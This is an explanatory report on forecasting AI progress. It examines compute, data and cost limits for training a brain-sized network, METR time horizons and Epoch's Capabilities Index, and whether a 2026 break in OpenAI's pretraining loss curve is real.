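Training the brain-sized network would take 2,400 times as much compute as training Grok 4, which is still the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach that level in the spring of 2030.

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether such growth was physically possible. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates the largest run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade:

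| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images, video and sound | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as signals pass through the network and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the limits together, the study forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible. Such a run would draw about 6 gigawatts and use almost 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the study came out. The brain-sized network would need six times as much compute, and therefore about 36 gigawatts and 120 million H100s. Both figures are within the study's ranges, but 36 gigawatts is near the top of its range and equals about 8% of average US electricity production in 2023.

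Two years later, the forecast is holding up fairly well. The study assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 at that rate, the largest training run had to be about 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and Grok 4 used five times that. By December 2026, the largest run should be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No known run is that large, but companies seldom publish how much compute they use.

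Chip supply is growing fast enough. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google-designed chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The study had forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

The study also assumed that one company would own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, near the bottom of that range.

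Power demand has grown quickly too. The study expected US data centers to have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030. Wright and colleagues estimated the world's AI demand at 44 gigawatts already. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes, US demand is 22 gigawatts with four years to go. The 30-gigawatt and 44-gigawatt estimates may not count the same things, though. In later work with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, less than half of what the brain-sized network needs.

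Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At that rate, training the brain-sized network would take about 250 years. Lee expected the largest site to manage 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would reduce the time to 22 years. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. If that continued, one site could train the network in nine months by late 2030.

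Growth of fivefold a year until 2030 is optimistic, however. If training runs grow that fast while the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles every year, which can't last long. Longer runs have also provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Without that third, growth would slow to about threefold a year and the date would move to late 2031. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the date would be 2034.

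Like the 2024 study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that the trends can continue to 2030. It lists nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

All these dates are earlier than 2042, when the size trend reaches 10¹⁴ parameters. They show when a company could train a dense network of that size if it devoted all its resources to one run. The size trend is a better guide to what companies will choose to do, and for the last five years they have mostly chosen to use compute in other ways.

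### Two thousand trillion tokens

The brain-sized network would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 2,000 trillion. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion, and Epoch AI estimated that the whole indexed web had 500 trillion after removing duplicates, with a range of 100 to 3,000 trillion. The web is growing slowly and may be only 50% larger by 2030. Bell recounts in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people know it would end because there is only one internet.

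Developers also discard most web text. FineWeb's developers, who built a public collection of web text, discarded about 85% of what they started with. Discarding the same share of the indexed web would leave 75 trillion tokens, and the brain-sized network would have to train on them 27 times.

Training on repeated text is less effective than training on new text, and nobody knows how well it would work at this scale. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to networks trained for less than one pass over most of their text, although Chinchilla's training included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. Kricheli and colleagues discuss a version of the formula for repeated text that replaces D with an effective number of tokens. Epoch AI allowed for up to ten passes in its most generous estimate.

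The developer could also make do with less text, which by this formula would raise the loss only slightly. With 500 trillion tokens, each read once, the predicted loss is 1.833, compared with 1.829 for the full amount. Training would then take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a quarter of the compute needed for the full amount. With 75 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.841, still well below the trillion-parameter network's 1.878.

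But 75 trillion tokens is less than one per parameter, and the formula is least reliable at such low ratios. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute.

Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, in Epoch AI's central estimate, and sound might add up to 100 trillion. How much they would help a network with language is uncertain.

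The other source is AI-written text. In a scheme Epoch AI says could work, an existing model reasons step by step, using ten times the usual compute per answer, and its answers become as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. A new model then learns from them. Generating the text would take about as much compute as training on it, so the brain-sized network's total would double to 2.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Where checking is unreliable, mistakes get into the training text, and a model that learns mainly from other models' output may stop improving or get worse. Epoch AI left AI-written text out of its forecast for that reason.

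### The price

Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. If Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost $500 million, a round figure in that range, the brain-sized network would cost 2,400 times as much, or $1.2 trillion. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, that cost would fall to about $160 billion by mid-2030.

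One company might be able to pay that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would spend $160 billion in about four years. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and another year of that growth would bring it to about $160 billion a year. However, that money has to cover research and serving customers as well as training.

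A company might not want to spend $160 billion on a predicted improvement of 0.049 in loss, since reinforcement learning has improved models a great deal without improving loss at all.

### Hardware with fixed parameters

Running the network would be expensive too. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ parameters fill 100 terabytes. One Rubin chip, which moves 22 terabytes a second, would need 4.5 seconds to read them once, and a dense network needs all of them for every token it generates. Developers split the reading across many chips and use each read to answer many users at once, but the amount to read grows with the network. Wright and colleagues calculate that 10¹⁸ parameters would take up 250 square meters of today's densest flash memory, and that reading them at a trillion bits a second would take 90 days.

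They propose to stop moving the parameters by having the manufacturer build the trained network into the material of the device. They call this a physical foundation model. One design is a block of glass with a fine internal structure. Light carries the input into the glass, the structure bends and mixes the light as the network's layers would, and detectors on the far side read the output. Each parameter takes up a cube roughly one wavelength across. For light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimeter, 10¹⁴ parameters would fit in 100 cubic centimeters, and 10¹⁵ in a liter.

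A less radical form of this already exists. The startup Taalas has built a chip with the 8 billion parameters of a small Llama model wired into it. It reportedly runs about ten times as fast as a graphics chip and uses about a tenth of the power. The glass block is still only a rough calculation. Wright and colleagues think it could plausibly hold 10¹⁵ parameters, and perhaps even 10¹⁸, but nobody has built one anywhere near that size. The owner also couldn't update most of the parameters, so the manufacturer would have to make a new device for each new model, about once a year.

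If this worked, it would remove the main reason to keep networks small. Developers now train small networks on extra text because large ones are so expensive to run. If running them were very cheap, the best choice would move back towards larger networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

The device wouldn't reduce the compute needed for training, because it can only run a network that has already been trained. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a network with 10¹⁵ parameters would take 1.2 × 10³² FLOP. That is 100 times the training compute of the brain-sized network and slightly above Epoch AI's highest estimate of the limit that delays between chips place on training. Wright and colleagues leave this problem open, and accept that nobody would adopt the hardware if training models for it were infeasible.

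## Extrapolate measured performance

Parameters, FLOP and loss are proxies for what most people want to forecast, which is what AI will be able to do. A forecaster can instead skip the comparison with the brain and extrapolate measured performance directly. The threshold then comes from human work, such as a project that takes a skilled person a month, so nobody has to decide how many parameters equal one synapse. But performance has no natural unit, so researchers have to invent one, and the forecast depends heavily on which unit they choose.

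### How METR builds a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. In one of the easiest, which takes people three seconds, the model has to pick out a type of file from four names. In one of the hardest, which takes people eight hours, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

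METR paid experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. It rated each task at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people completed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes counts as 60 minutes. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

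chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people. METR fits h and β to each model's results separately. The model's chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is its time horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of the horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

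A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people. Tasks at the horizon also don't all have a 50% chance of success. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

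### The doubling time

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 reached 110 minutes just over six years later. That is 11.7 doublings, or one every 193 days. A line fitted to all the leading models of the period gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this doubling time more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and so has less effect on the doubling time.

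Growth has been faster since 2024, though estimates of how much faster differ. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days from January to August 2025. METR (2026) estimated 109 days for the period since 2024, then 89 days after enlarging its set of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two figures describe slightly different trends.

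*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
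| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| Greenblatt, January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR, since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10× |
| METR, since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10× |

Going from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours in 17 months takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 116 days. The original trend would have reached only about ten hours by then.

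### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it was running out of them. From May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these are estimates. Timing people on such long tasks would be very expensive. At four attempts per task, 100 tasks of 40 hours each would take 16,000 hours of skilled work, six times the total for the original study.

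The update also added tasks that no program can mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

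### Two dates from one horizon

If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a working month of 167 hours was 2.1 doublings away and a working year of 2,000 hours was 5.6. Multiplying each number of doublings by the doubling time and adding the result to September 2026 gives the forecast dates.

| Target | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | November 2027 | spring 2027 |
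| One year of work | late 2029 | spring 2028 |

If the estimate of the present horizon is ten times too high, every date comes 3.3 doublings later, which is a year at the faster rate and almost two years at the slower one. The original study predicted a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The trend now reaches that horizon before mid-2028, even at the old doubling time.

Experts have found this hard to forecast even a year ahead. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, so she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The working week reported in November is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the set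 of tasks changed in between.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizon covers one kind of work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, which raises the problem that models from different years have seldom taken the same ones. Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, a method from human examinations that estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time:

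chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 gets 73% of questions of difficulty 0 right and 12% of questions of difficulty 3. A model of ability 4 gets 98% and 73%. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch AI can place a model from 2022 and one from 2026 on the same scale.

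Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Both reference points are AI models, so no score on the index corresponds to human performance. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 28 points in two years, but nobody can say how much of the gap to human performance that would close.

The index is more useful for checking whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI tested this on four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using data mostly from 2023 onwards. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a certain date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point to the fitted part and repeated the test.

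Three of the measures had begun to rise faster: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The first reasoning model came out in 2024, which matches the timing of the change in METR's doubling time.

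Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress did not speed up because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

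Several curves that keep accelerating fit the data almost as well as the pair of lines. Epoch AI's test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up but a poor guide to the years ahead, because curves that match until 2026 can differ by decades on when AI will reach some distant level. A slowdown is similarly hard to forecast because, as METR points out, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

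### How much the method affects the answer

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable:

- Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
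- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

METR has also corrected its curve fitting. METR (2026) explains that until March 2026, its program added a penalty to the fit, so it did not find the values of h and β that best matched the results.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. If we square the scores, they become 1, 4, 9 and 16, and progress seems to accelerate. If we take the logarithms of the original scores, it seems to slow down. All three scales rank the models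 identically, and we can't tell from the test results alone which one is right.

Time horizons have this problem too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

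Human time still has an advantage over an arbitrary index, because an employer knows what a week of work is worth. A forecaster who only wants to predict when AI will be able to do week-long tasks doesn't need equal units, as long as the trend holds until then.

### Tests and real jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it timed were new to them. An employee who has worked on a project for years is much faster. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and that AI succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only 27 to 96 minutes of an experienced employee's work.

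Passing an automatic test is also easier than satisfying a colleague. One study in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard programming test.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on work that AI does inside each company. At an 80% success rate, AI's time horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart with the Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times higher.

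Some of that gap may come from whose work was timed. If the companies' figures refer to experienced staff, the difference Kwa and colleagues found could explain a factor of 5 to 18. A constant gap of 33 times would shift forecasts by only about a year and a half, because it equals about five doublings at the current rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The original METR study, however, found similar growth on its messier and tidier tasks. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but if Naam is right, we can't use METR's doubling time to forecast dates for real work.

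### Saturation and cost

As a model fails less often, a test measures its ability less precisely. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR had 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress.

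Longer tasks may not fix this. Cotra argues that very long tasks are not a separate kind of difficulty, because people can split them up. Several programmers can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month-long project consists of pieces that different people could build at once. If an AI can do the pieces and keep good records, it may be able to handle a project of any length. She thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a large project is itself a long task. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* raises the possibility that researchers will be able to tell whether AI makes them ten times as productive, but not whether its time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

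Time horizons also don't account for the cost of running a model. Reasoning models do more computation per answer than their predecessors, and Epoch AI lists this among the changes that coincided with the acceleration. Some of the gain may therefore come from spending more on each task. That spending can keep growing while AI is cheaper than a person. If a person costs $100 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $4,000. A model that costs $500 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1,000 per success, plus the cost of checking. But if the cost per task grew faster than the length of the tasks, AI would eventually cost more than the person. A forecast of when AI will replace workers should therefore include a maximum cost per task as well as a time horizon.

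### Abilities that appear suddenly

Any trend in performance could fail if abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got about 80%. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this jump. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

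Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and the whole answer counts as wrong if any symbol is wrong:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

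The left column can rise steadily while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size when nearly correct answers received partial credit.

They are right about the cause in such cases, but an accountant needs the whole sum to be correct. Partial credit helps a forecaster predict an ability only if the forecaster knows what to score and how high the partial score must be before the ability becomes useful.

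The same arithmetic helps explain why horizons can grow so fast. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that causes it to fail the task, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant error rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

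*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews existing data to see how often scores on particular tasks improve predictably, along a simple curve, as pretraining loss falls. Scores did so in only 39% of cases. In others, they jumped, got worse or followed no clear pattern, and small changes to the experiment could turn one kind of result into another.

METR's horizon and the Capabilities Index are smoother because they combine many tasks. If 200 tasks each go from failure to success at a different time, the total rises gradually. Forecasts of average performance are therefore more reliable than forecasts of any single ability. But whether AI can do a job may depend on one or two abilities that nobody can predict, such as judging which research idea is worth a month of work.

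### What forecasters make of the trends

Forecasters who rely on these trends tend to expect human-level AI much sooner than a broad panel of experts does. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published an eight-parameter model that forecasts AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. METR (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, whose developers used time horizons to set the threshold for automating programming.

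Some forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own work on research. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model in 2023, nevertheless updated strongly towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report* (2026).

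The panel's dates are much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 under the same assumption. Together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%).

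Much of the difference arises because the two forecasts answer different questions. Kwa's model covers one field, where computers can check much of the work. The panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Most of the panel would also have to agree that such AI exists. AI could automate its own development years before it met that standard in law, teaching and management.

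But the panel also expected slower progress on METR's own test. Its median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which would take until February 2027 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached an 80% horizon of eight hours, because a 50% horizon of 40 hours usually goes with an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours.

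These misses are a good reason to make the panel's dates for programming earlier. They are weaker evidence against its 2050 date for AGI. The panel could be wrong about how fast AI improves at work that a computer can check and still be right that judgment, context and dealing with people will take decades longer.

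## Test the trend for a break

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index both began to rise faster in 2024, so forecasts that extended the older slopes gave dates that were too late. A trend break is a date after which a measured quantity changes at a clearly different rate. But a chart can also bend because someone changed the test, or because a few points happened to fall in a pattern that looks like a break. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 are a useful example because they seem to contain a very sharp break, and people disagree about its cause.

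### The two-line fit

These are some of the losses OpenAI published, as reported by overfeed.news and by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
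| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a date T, where the loss is L:

- before T: loss = L − 0.022 × (t − T)
- after T: loss = L − 0.156 × (t − T)

Here t is time in years. The lines meet in February 2026, nine months before GPT-6.2 Astra, at an L of about 0.88. The later line is 7.1 times as steep. The earlier line would have reached only 0.86 by November, so GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.10 below it. A fall of that size would take more than four years at the earlier rate.

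Cotra and her colleagues left the internal model out of the fit. This was sensible, because OpenAI's chart dates the other models by their release. An unreleased model appears months early by comparison, so including it would make the later line steeper even if the rate of progress had not changed.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have two more numbers to adjust: a second slope and the date of the break. The Bayesian information criterion, a common way to correct for this, gives each fit a score, and the lower score wins:

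score = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

S is the sum of the squared errors, n the number of points and k the number of fitted parameters. With 13 points, two extra parameters add 2 × ln 13 = 5.1 to the penalty, so the two-line fit scores better only if it reduces S by at least about a third. OpenAI's losses probably pass this test, since they barely moved for nearly three years and then fell quickly.

The criterion is too lenient when a program has searched for the best break date, because some date will look like a break even in random data. A stricter test is to generate thousands of artificial series with one slope and the same amount of scatter, find the best break in each, and count how often it improves the fit at least as much as the real one did. The 13 models are also not all independent observations. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, most likely because OpenAI built them on the same base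 model.

The figure of seven is much less certain than the break. A line fitted to the six pre-2026 models in the table falls by 0.029 a year. Without GPT-3.5, it falls by 0.009. Dividing 0.156 by these two slopes gives ratios of about 5 and 18, so removing that one model more than triples the ratio. The ratio is this sensitive because the earlier slope is close to zero. METR's own estimates range from 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

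### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

In a scaling law, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, that part shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop gets smaller. With an exponent of 0.05 and fivefold growth in compute each year, it shrinks by 7.7% a year. Starting from 1.00, it falls by 0.077 in the first year, 0.071 in the second and 0.066 in the third.

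For the loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, compute or its equivalent in better methods would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Fivefold growth a year would have to become about 80,000-fold (5⁷), which no company could keep up. So either the years before 2026 were unusually slow, or something other than the usual growth in compute and methods lowered the loss.

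### Tokenizer and test set

A forecaster should rule out a change in the measurement before looking for a real-world cause of a break. Don't Worry About the Vase raises a concern about a change of tokenizer, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. It could, however, have made the earlier slope look too flat. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Measured in the new tokens, GPT-3.5's loss would be 1.04 instead of 0.99, and GPT-4's 0.96 instead of 0.91. The line through the six early models would then fall by 0.053 a year instead of 0.029, and the later slope would be only three times as steep as the earlier one.

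A second, unannounced change of tokenizer could in principle explain the drop in loss in 2026. To lower the loss from 0.88 to 0.76 with no gain in skill, the new tokenizer would have to split the same text into about 15% more tokens. Developers usually switch to tokenizers that produce fewer tokens, because longer tokens make a model cheaper to run.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small set makes every loss less certain. Because all the models are evaluated on the same set, some of the resulting error affects them equally and cancels out when we compare them. The rest should scatter the points at random, whereas the losses fell steadily through 2026.

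Ord's more specific criticism is that the test consists of code, and developers have been training recent models on more code. Losses could then fall quickly on code while barely changing on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text did well on the others, and his main result hardly changed when he used a different kind.

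However, Ivanov's sample did not include OpenAI's models, and a company's own codebase may be less typical than public code, so his result makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses for ordinary prose.

### A larger run after two years of failures

If the measurement is sound, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed its problems with large pretraining runs, applied two years' worth of ordinary improvements, and used computing power that had been building up in the meantime. gw (2026) proposes this as the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, without claiming to know that it happened. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research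 coming to fruition at once. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for another one before GPT-6.2 Astra.

The loss fell by 0.059 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 0.057 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, so these three models lie almost on a straight line, without a break. Most of the models in between have losses above that line, as they would if progress had stalled and then caught up. The steep slope since February may therefore be partly a return to an older trend, though three chosen points can't prove this.

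A catch-up of this kind should look like a jump, after which the loss falls at something like its old rate. To test for a jump, a forecaster can fit

loss = a − b × t − s × (1 after the break, 0 before it)

where s is the size of the jump and b stays the same throughout. If this fits as well as two slopes, there is no good reason to extend the steep one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried something similar with capability scores from METR's report on Anthropic. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched those scores quite well. METR had rejected a jump with no change of slope. Over a short series, a jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart, and OpenAI's steep segment covers only nine months.

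### Better methods and AI research

Better methods can lower loss without larger runs. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in what models can do.

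Steady progress in methods would produce a steady fall in loss, not a sudden change of slope. A sudden change needs either one very large discovery or many smaller ones that take effect together. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how smaller discoveries could take effect together. Some methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In the paper's made-up example, a mixture of experts is worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times the compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company spent two years inventing such methods before a large run succeeded, it would see most of their benefit at once. The change of slope would then come from both the better methods and the larger run.

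The third candidate is AI's own work on research, which METR credited with most of the speed-up it found at Anthropic. If pretraining at OpenAI had also doubled in speed, a slope of 0.022 would become 0.044, and something else would have to explain the remaining factor of 3.5.

OpenAI's account also suggests that AI was not the main cause. Pachocki wrote in November that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If those advances are still to come, they can't have caused the break in February 2026. AI may still have contributed by writing code and running experiments.

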